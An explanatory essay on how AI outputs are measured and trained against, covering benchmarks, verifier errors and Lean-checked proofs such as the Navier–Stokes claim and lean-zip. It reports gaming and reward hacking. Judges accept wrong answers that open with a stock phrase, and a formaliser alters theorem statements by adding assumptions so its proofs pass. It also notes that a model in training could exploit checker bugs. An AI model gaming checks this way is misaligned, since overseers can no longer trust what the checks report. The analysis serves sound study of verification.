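# Which domains allow formal or operational measurement as a target for AI behaviour

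## Four kinds of target and what makes one reliable

A target is whatever developers train an AI system's outputs towards, or judge them against afterwards. The target for a chess program is simple because the program wins or loses. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write essays, proofs, software and medical advice, and most of this work has no single result that separates a good output from a bad one. Developers therefore have to choose a target, and the trained system depends heavily on their choice.

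Targets fall into four kinds, although many real ones combine two or more.

- A formal specification is a statement in a precise language that an output provably meets or fails. The rules of sudoku are an everyday case: a completed grid obeys them or breaks them, and anyone can check which.
- An operational metric is a number that gets its meaning from the procedure that produces it. If a railway counts a train as on time when it arrives within five minutes of the timetable, that rule defines punctuality, and a ten-minute rule would give a different figure for the same trains.
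- A verified measurement is a reading of something in the world, by a procedure with a known error that others can repeat. A patient's temperature on a calibrated thermometer is one.
- A learned preference is a target that developers infer from people's choices between outputs, much as a streaming service guesses from past choices which film a viewer would like. For language models, developers usually train a second model on such choices, the reward model, to score new outputs. Training a system towards those scores goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

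In training, the system produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In evaluation, the score only measures how a finished system performed. A fault in the target therefore makes an evaluation result wrong, but in training the algorithm acts on the fault repeatedly, which shifts the system's behaviour towards whatever earned the undeserved score.

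Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which a verifier supplies the reward in place of a reward model. A verifier is any program, model or procedure that accepts or rejects an output. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the method for tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes an answer, a fixed function checks it, and the model receives a set reward if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, still rely on large amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) alongside RLVR. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality,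 so subjective and context-dependent tasks still need human feedback.

### When no answer key exists

The simplest verifiers compare an output with the correct answer, or ground truth. Many tasks have no ground truth available, and the remedy depends on why it is missing.

Sometimes the truth exists but nobody knows it. A mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true can still check a proposed proof line by line. In other cases the truth will be known only later. A forecaster can commit to a probability for next month's rainfall now and be scored when the month is over. The hardest case is when informed people disagree about what would count as true. Two people who know the same facts about a joke may disagree on whether it is toxic because they disagree about what toxicity is. Toxicity is then a contested concept, like fairness, so neither a proof nor waiting will settle the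 question.

Disputed questions are easy to mistake for merely difficult ones, because raters disagree on both. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Evaluators normally check such a judge by collecting several human ratings of each item, merging them into one "gold label", and counting how often the judge agrees with it. The paper attributes variation in the human ratings to raters interpreting the task differently, losing concentration, or having to pick one option on the form when they find two reasonable. Only the lapses in concentration are errors in the ordinary sense, but a merged label treats all of the variation as error.

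They propose asking each rater to select every option that seems reasonable to them. On a yes-or-no question about toxicity, this distinguishes a rater who would accept either answer from one who is sure. The judge that performs best under the usual validation procedure can be among the worst under theirs. Hiring more raters would average out lapses in concentration but wouldn't remove differences in interpretation.

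### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have measured contested concepts such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI should borrow their methods. They adapt a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is the broad range of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which specifies the observable things the concept consists of or causes. The instrument is the procedure used to measure the concept, such as instructions for human annotators, a classifier or a scoring rule. The measurements are the numbers the instrument produces.

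Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes every social group and every view of what demeans it. To systematize it, a team might limit itself to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list linguistic patterns that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an inanimate object or a disease. The team defines the extent of demeaning text in an output as the number of times these patterns occur. To build the instrument, the team decides who will count the patterns (sociolinguists, members of the groups, or cheaper crowdworkers), writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, runs pilot studies, and chooses how to add up the counts. It then applies the instrument to a sample of outputs to get the measurements.

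A complaint that the final number is too low may be a dispute about the concept or about the instrument. A disabled person might point out that calling disabled people "inspirational" can be demeaning, and that the list of patterns omits it. More careful annotators would not resolve this dispute about the concept, because they would still be working from the incomplete list. If an auditor instead finds a software bug that drops one pattern from the total, a programmer can fix the instrument without anyone changing their mind about what demeans people. Wallach and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the two kinds of dispute, because people with no training in machine learning can debate a written definition but can rarely do so when the definition exists only inside a classifier.

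*The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) makes much the same distinction for economics, between conceptual uncertainty about how to define the thing of interest and statistical uncertainty about how accurately a procedure applies the definition. Statistical methods are far better developed for the second problem. Language models have made the first more visible, since a researcher can now ask for dozens of plausible definitions of a term such as "economic policy uncertainty", each with a slightly different boundary. Dell and Rambachan think that choosing among them still requires theory and knowledge of the subject, and that a model that drafts the definitions cannot make the choice.

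AI researchers often skip the definition altogether. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, for which crowdworkers received only a general description of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. The problem also affects subjects that look objective. Tests of mathematical reasoning are based on different ideas of what it is, with one focused on problem-solving ability and another on potential contributions to research.

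Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things they could not verify directly, such as personality. The paper reviews 445 language model benchmarks, each consisting of a dataset and a scoring rule. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the review found that more than half of the benchmarks rested on a contested definition or on none, and slightly less than half came with no reported evidence or justification of their validity. Branford and Kraft contrast benchmarks with rulers and scales, which measure their object directly.

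One way to examine construct validity is to check which tests agree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks that measure different concepts should agree less. Benchmarks that share a safety label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly. In some analyses, a shared scoring method predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

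Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. A typical question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also note that this score is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. A developer who relied on it could mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

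These correlations call for some caution because a general ability may raise a model's scores on many tests at once, and the analysis does not remove that effect. Safety tests may also agree weakly because the concept has several parts, even if no individual test is faulty. Still, OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, did well in this analysis. It correlated much more strongly with other tests of the same fault than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

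### Five questions, and the verifier's law

Before relying on a target, a developer or regulator can ask five questions about it:

1. Do informed people agree on the definition?
2. Can someone run the check cheaply, and soon after the output appears?
3. How often does the check err in each direction, by passing a wrong output (a false accept) or failing a right one (a false reject)?
4. Does the check hold up when a system optimises against it?
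5. What does the target leave out?

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a similar list for a different purpose in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily solutions to that task can be checked. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His five conditions are that everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the quality of the solution, and the score can be used to rank many solutions to one problem.

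Agreement appears on both lists, and Wei's conditions on speed and scale correspond to whether the check takes few resources and gives results soon. His condition of low noise covers errors, though a single correlation does not show their direction. It arguably covers omissions as well, if "quality" includes everything that people want from the output. The ability to rank solutions has no equivalent among the five questions because it affects how fast a system learns more than whether it learns the right thing. Wei's list has no condition on how the check behaves under optimisation pressure. He observes that deep learning has optimised virtually anything people can measure. This is useful when the measure is sound but worrying when it is slightly off.

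Wei notes that checking is sometimes harder than producing. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that takes one sentence to propose could take years to test on a population. He also points out that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or writing a thorough set of tests for a program.

Some alignment researchers dispute the intuition that checking a solution is usually easier than producing one. They argue that the intuition comes from problems people selected because their solutions are easy to check, which makes it nearly circular. Their counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. The usual reply is that whoever requests a program can ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof that it stops, and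 reject anything too obscure to check.

That reply is convincing where the producer can supply such evidence, but weaker for claims that something is absent. A researcher can show that software has a security hole by breaking in, but the claim that it has no holes covers every possible attack, so no single demonstration can settle it without a formal proof. This suggests that fewer tasks may be easy to verify than everyday experience implies, particularly if the system producing the output has been optimised to pass the check. It does not refute the verifier's law, which concerns tasks that are easy to verify.

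### What errors do

Even a fairly accurate verifier can mislead when good outputs are rare, so its error rates mean little without the share of outputs that were right to begin with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are right. A verifier with a false reject rate of 10% and a false accept rate of 5% would accept 90 of the right outputs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so only two thirds of the outputs it accepted would be right. That figure would rise to about 95% on an easier task where half of the outputs were right, and fall to about 15% if only 1% were right.

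Published error figures need careful reading because they may not be false reject rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that over 38% of the answers a rule-based mathematics checker marked wrong were right, often because the checker could not recognise an equivalent way of writing the answer. That figure is the share of rejected answers that were right, which can be very different from the false reject rate. In the example above, the false reject rate is 10%, but only about 1% of the rejected outputs (10 of 865) are right.

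Training tolerates random errors better than evaluation does. With the same verifier, and a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a right output earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.85, but right outputs still earn more, so training still moves in the right direction. Cai and colleagues show that this holds whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1. If *a* is the false accept rate and *r* the false reject rate, a developer can also undo the distortion on average by replacing each observed reward *R* with

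(*R* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

In the example, an accepted output would then count as about 1.12 and a rejected one as about −0.06, so right outputs average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Cai and colleagues tested this correction and a second one on small models solving mathematics problems, and report results close to those of training without verifier errors. They estimated the false reject rate during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a second checker.

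The formula assumes that the verifier is equally likely to err on every wrong output. Real verifiers often err on particular kinds of output, and a system in training can learn to produce them. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase promising to solve the problem step by step. In the example, a false accept rate of 35% would reduce the share of accepted outputs that are right from two thirds to 22%. A developer who had measured the rate before training, on answers without the phrase, would have no warning of this. Scoring well without doing what the target was meant to represent is called reward hacking.

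Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Strong optimisation pushes towards cases where the measure diverges from the goal, including cases that were previously too rare to matter.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, warns that automatic scoring of "verifiable" tasks is easy and repeatable, but the score may not match the goal. It rates the gap between the two as small for mathematics problems with a definite final answer. The gap is larger for questions that a system answers by searching documents, because the usual score measures overlap with a reference answer and can reward an imprecise extract.

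Omissions are harder to detect than errors, because a target can work as designed and still miss something people care about. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem does not examine the reasoning, so a lucky guess and a sound derivation earn the same reward. Similarly, Wallach and colleagues point out that a company using the measure of demeaning text to suppress such text might also block replies to people from the demeaned groups who had asked for help writing about their own experiences.

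## Mathematics: machine-checked proofs and the Navier–Stokes claim

Research mathematics is mostly reasoning, so checking only the final answer is of little use. Anyone who claims a new theorem must supply a proof, an argument that derives the theorem step by step from accepted starting points. Other mathematicians then check the proof. A proof assistant is a program that does the logical part of this checking, and the best-known AI results of 2026 used one called Lean.

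### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. For example, a user might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user first defines a whole number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = *k* + *k*. The statement is then that for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, if both are even, *m* + *n* is even. By the definition, there are whole numbers *a* and *b* such that *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*. The user gives *a* + *b* as the number that makes the sum even, and Lean checks that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), which follows from the rules of addition. If the user had given *a* × *b* instead, the equation would not follow and Lean would reject the proof.

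People and AI systems write Lean proofs in a shorthand. Lean expands the shorthand into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Mistakes in the software that searches for proofs or suggests steps don't cause Lean to accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks that software's output. Users can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

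Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof, marked by a placeholder, or add an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Either would make any theorem easy to prove, so a strict check rejects files with placeholders and allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel needs no answer key, so it can check proofs on questions that nobody has settled. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses it to test AI systems on 68 open conjectures. A system succeeds if it produces a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Earlier benchmarks of open problems asked for an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties, but most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. For one of these benchmarks, the organisers estimate that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would fail those. In *FrontierMath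 Erdős*, a system can succeed whether a conjecture is true or false, unless the conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

A failed attempt is much less informative than an accepted proof. A system may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on known results that Mathlib lacks. As a measure of mathematical ability, the check therefore has few false accepts but possibly many false rejects.

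### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wondered whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.

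On September 8, 2026, OpenAI claimed a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a written proof and a formalisation in Lean. According to the company's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post of the same title, OpenAI's agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, spent another 17 hours on the Lean version. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 agents worked on the equations and that OpenAI will not try to win the prize.

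The written proof is 166 pages long. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was correct but found it very hard to read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 6, 2026) shows why Lean's acceptance of the formalisation does not guarantee that the paper is right, though a reader who cannot follow the paper may assume it does.

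They begin with a school-level example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither (*x* − 1)² nor *x* + 1 is negative in that range. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the original expression is 1, but the faulty version gives −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it found the right factorisation and returned a valid proof. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

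In OpenAI's proof they document two mismatches. One is in a lemma, a smaller result on the way to the main theorem. The lemma takes a function *F* and limits the size of a second function computed from it, written *N*⁻¹*F*. Size here covers the function's values and its derivatives, which measure how fast the function changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. If ‖*G*‖ᵣ stands for the largest value that a function *G* or any of its first *r* derivatives reaches, the lemma in the paper is

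‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄,

where *C*ₘ is a constant. The closest theorem in the Lean files has *m* + 5 in place of *m* + 4. It is a weaker result, because it needs control over one more derivative of *F* to reach the same conclusion. The difference comes from the method. Both arguments add up an infinite series, and the Lean version uses one whose terms shrink faster, which costs an extra derivative.

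The other mismatch occurs in a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using one measure of how far apart the two flows are. The Lean version uses different inequalities, and its bound also depends on how sharply the difference between the flows varies in space. The paper's bound can't be derived from the Lean one.

Neither mismatch reveals an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. A weaker lemma does not undermine the Lean proof, which reaches the main theorem by its own route. But it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the paper's lemmas, because Lean has not checked those lemmas as the paper states them.

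This happens because no step in the formalisation process compares the Lean proof with the written one. An AI system starts with a theorem already stated in Lean and a written proof in English, then drafts a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Lean's check measures whether the theorem has a proof, but readers took it as a measure of whether the written proof was correct.

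Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is hard in principle, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program will stop, which no algorithm can do. That rules out a translator that works perfectly on every possible text, but people or models could still translate most actual papers well.

OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen similarly thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem but differs in content from the paper. Both sides therefore treat the theorem as sound. The argument in the 166-page paper still has to be checked by human readers, who so far have reported believing it more than understanding it.

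The same question arises on a larger scale for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6 under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the count slightly lower, at 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without one could contain errors. A Lean proof makes the theorem far more trustworthy, but someone would still have to compare the proof with the manuscript before relying on the written argument.

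### When the statement is not the one people meant

Lean checks the proof of a statement exactly as its author wrote it. People must judge whether that statement expresses the intended question, which can be difficult even before anyone writes the problem in Lean. The official Navier–Stokes problem, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Institute, can be solved by proving any one of several statements. Option C allows an external force, such as gravity, to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses this option with a force designed to cause blow-up.

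Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind the version without a force and find OpenAI's force contrived. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the method cannot work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considered the Clay problem settled but the more important problem unsolved. The fault lay in the official wording, not in the translation into Lean. The wording permitted an easier problem than the one most specialists were working on, and a system that searches for any acceptable solution has no reason to avoid the easier one.

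On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming blow-up with no external force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement matched the real problem.

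Problem 741 on a list of questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians have several precise definitions of density. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. Each version is a legitimate theorem or conjecture, and checking a proof in Lean cannot establish which one Erdős meant.

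Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, measured how often an AI system gets the statement wrong. Their system turned 20 research papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean projects, all of which passed Lean's checks with no placeholders. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two to each paper. They judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. (The counts for individual papers add up to 497 items, which would lower the rate to 95.2%.) Thirteen papers had no discrepancies, but in the worst one a quarter of the items were unfaithful.

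Part of the problem was that the system could alter a statement while trying to prove it. After repeated failures, it could add an assumption it judged to be missing. The reviewers accepted this when the rest of the paper supported the assumption. In an example they rejected, the system assumed key facts it should have derived, which made the theorem easier to prove than the original. Lean accepted the result because it had no access to the original. A benchmark can prevent this failure by fixing the statement before the system starts, though that statement may itself be wrong.

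Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to automate part of the experts' comparison. They count a Lean statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. One common error is to swap "for every" and "there is", which turns "for every lock there is a key that opens it" into "there is one key that opens every lock". Another error is to drop a condition.

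The method uses a language model to generate claims that should follow from the English sentence and claims that should not, then tests in Lean which of them follow from the formal statement. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, it caught 89.6% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. Lean's basic check that a statement is well formed caught 41.2% of the unfaithful statements, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%.

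If those rates held for 1,000 statements of which 43 were unfaithful, about the proportion that Bai and colleagues found, the method would flag 39 of the 43 and miss four. It would also flag 29 faithful statements, so an expert would have 68 to read instead of 1,000. These figures may be optimistic, because the method looks for the same kinds of error that the benchmark labels. The method also cannot detect some differences in mathematical convention.

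For a famous problem, experts can read the formal statement and check that it matches the problem. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved the first part of another Millennium Prize Problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations central to particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how they checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published. Comparing the formalisation with the problem Needed expertise in physics, and the physicists relied on Lean to check the logic.

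### When the checker is wrong

Even when the theorem is stated correctly, the reliability of a proof depends on the software that checks it. A Lean file can run code while Lean processes it, so an AI system could in principle interfere with the check instead of proving the theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. It is designed for submissions that may be attempts to cheat.

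Comparator receives a trusted copy of the statement and the untrusted submission, and processes each of them in isolation. It then requires that

- the submission proves a theorem identical to the trusted statement,
- every definition behind that statement is unchanged,
- the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and
- the kernel accepts the whole proof when it checks it again from the start.

Adamczewski and Bloom call an accepted proof definitive, but they list what the user still has to trust: the kernel, Comparator itself and the software that isolates the submission. A flaw in the kernel would be the most serious, since a false theorem could then satisfy every other condition. The kernel is small, which makes it easier to inspect, but it could still contain errors. A mathematician with an honest argument is unlikely to run into an obscure flaw, but an AI system in training may submit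 huge numbers of attempts, which makes it more likely to find one and learn to exploit it.

Running several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. On the same day as the new Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI, independent mathematicians ran it through several Lean proof-checkers, which all accepted it, so it could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. That is strong evidence about the logic, unless the checkers share a flaw.

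A machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. Hindustan Times noted a few days later that someone still had to confirm that the theorem at the top of the file was the real hypothesis, and that nobody outside the team had reported doing so. This takes far less work than reading 17 million lines, because the hypothesis fits in a sentence: all the non-trivial zeroes of a certain function lie on one vertical line. The reader would also need to check how the file defines the function. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

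An accepted proof is therefore "definitive" only if the statement is right and the checker is sound. If a checker turns out to be faulty, developers can repair it and run all the proofs through it again, because the proofs are files. This is an advantage over refereeing, since a referee's past judgement can't be rerun.

### FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof

FrontierMath Erdős shows what this kind of target can measure. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website on Erdős's problems. Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open problems on the site, taking only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing public library. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

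Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had no internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with varying set-ups and larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Those five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test.

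One of the extra solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of *n* whole numbers, none larger than *N*, in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and continued doubling gives one of any size with *N* = 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that *N* can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any fraction ε, however small, there are sets with *N* ≤ ε2ⁿ. Its cheapest disproof cost $405, so it did not count towards the benchmark score.

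First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, relies on human judgement rather than machine checking. Contributors set problems from their own research that they had solved but never published, and AI systems answer in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI tried all ten problems of the first round and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

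Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round, in which the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them. Each submission went to two or three referees, so there were at least 78 reviews. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This cannot be compared directly with the two out of 68 for the Erdős conjectures, because nobody had solved those conjectures before, while the First Proof problems had known, short solutions.

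First Proof can include mathematics that is awkward to write in Lean, and its referees can ask for revisions when an argument is basically right but has a gap, whereas Lean would reject it. But the referees' verdicts are partly subjective, and each new AI system requires another round of reviews. FrontierMath Erdős can test a new model on the same problems with the same standard of proof, and the only added expense is computing. Only the Lean version is practical for training, which requires verdicts on a very large number of attempts.

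### Interest, novelty and clarity

First Proof's referees also judged novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, none of which Lean checks. FrontierMath Erdős accounts for mathematical interest only through Bloom's choice of problems, which he calls "a very personal and subjective judgement". It scores a dull proof the same as an illuminating one.

Novelty is hard to judge, even for experts. Across repeated attempts, Astra disproved one conjecture about graphs six times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments, but they expect a proper opinion to take time. A small change to an existing method that everyone had missed may also solve an open problem. In the Navier–Stokes case, Howlett traces the idea of constructing a special force to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Lean would give the same result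 whether OpenAI's model had invented the approach or taken it from their papers.

Clarity is the most immediate problem. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and, as it stood, did not teach mathematicians much. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Alpöge similarly warned that, for the Riemann proof, his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out might make no sense. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians disagree about the worth of a proof that a computer has checked but no person has read in full.

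Until recently, a proof could only convince people who followed it, so checking a result meant understanding it. Lean can check a proof without anyone understanding it. Bloom worked through Astra's answer to the 1931 question and recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. His reading of the graph disproof also suggested a more precise result than the theorem Lean had checked. A system trained only to satisfy Lean's kernel would get no reward for either improvement.

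It also would not learn which questions to ask, because Lean can check a lemma only after someone has thought of it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

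## Programs proved correct: a compression library and the proposal to specify AI safety

Proof assistants can also check theorems about computer programs. Developers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results, whereas a proof can cover every input. Developers can write such proofs in Lean, or in Dafny and Verus, two languages designed for verifying software.

### A specification for sorting

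A proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, which usually has two parts. The precondition says what must be true of the input, and the postcondition says what must then be true of the output. If *P* is the precondition, *Q* the postcondition and *f* the program, the theorem to prove is

for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

The theorem promises nothing about inputs that break the precondition. A division program, for instance, might require that the divisor is not zero.

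Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest. Any list is a valid input, so there is no precondition. An obvious postcondition is that no number in the output is larger than the number after it. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that this useless program meets its specification.

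The developer could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. A program that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would still meet that condition, because both lists contain a 1 and a 3. The complete condition is that each number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input.

A simple program that meets both conditions sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the number it set aside before the first sorted number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Both conditions hold for an empty list. If they hold for every list of some length, they also hold for every list one number longer, because the insertion keeps the order and adds exactly one copy of the number set aside. They therefore hold for lists of every length, so this short argument covers infinitely many inputs.

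This specification still leaves out speed. A program that tried every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one would satisfy it, even though a list of 20 different numbers has more than two quintillion orderings.

### What the lean-zip proof covers

zlib is a widely used data-compression library written in C. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude produce a Lean version, now called lean-zip. Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, describes the experiment in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). With little human guidance, Claude wrote a readable version that passed zlib's existing tests, then stated and proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it always gives the same results as the first, was still in progress when de Moura wrote.

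The main theorem says that for any data *d* smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte) and any compression level *k*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

Compression therefore never loses or alters any data. The size limit is a precondition that comes from a step allowance Claude used in constructing the proof, not from compression itself. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

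On its own, this theorem has a gap like the one in the sorting example, because two programs that each copied their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The library also has to follow DEFLATE, the published format that zlib uses, so that other software can read its files. Senjak (2018) earlier wrote a formal specification of DEFLATE in Coq, another proof assistant. He pointed out that nobody can verify the specification itself, so he tested it on a standard collection of files.

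*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer's blog post, describes a later attempt to break lean-zip. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not see that the code was verified and give up early, and told Claude to look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual or malformed inputs. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two other bugs.

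One was a denial of service, a fault that lets an attacker crash a program. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip's file reader requested that much memory without checking the recorded size against the actual file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) therefore crashed it. Nobody had written a specification for the file reader, and the theorem covers only the compression and decompression functions.

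The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supplies memory and file access while a Lean program runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. The computer uses 64 bits for this sum, so the count restarts from zero at 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime would then reserve 23 bytes and allow much more data to be read into them, overwriting whatever was stored next to them. Lean's release notes (2026) record a fix on April 14, after which such a request produces an out-of-memory error.

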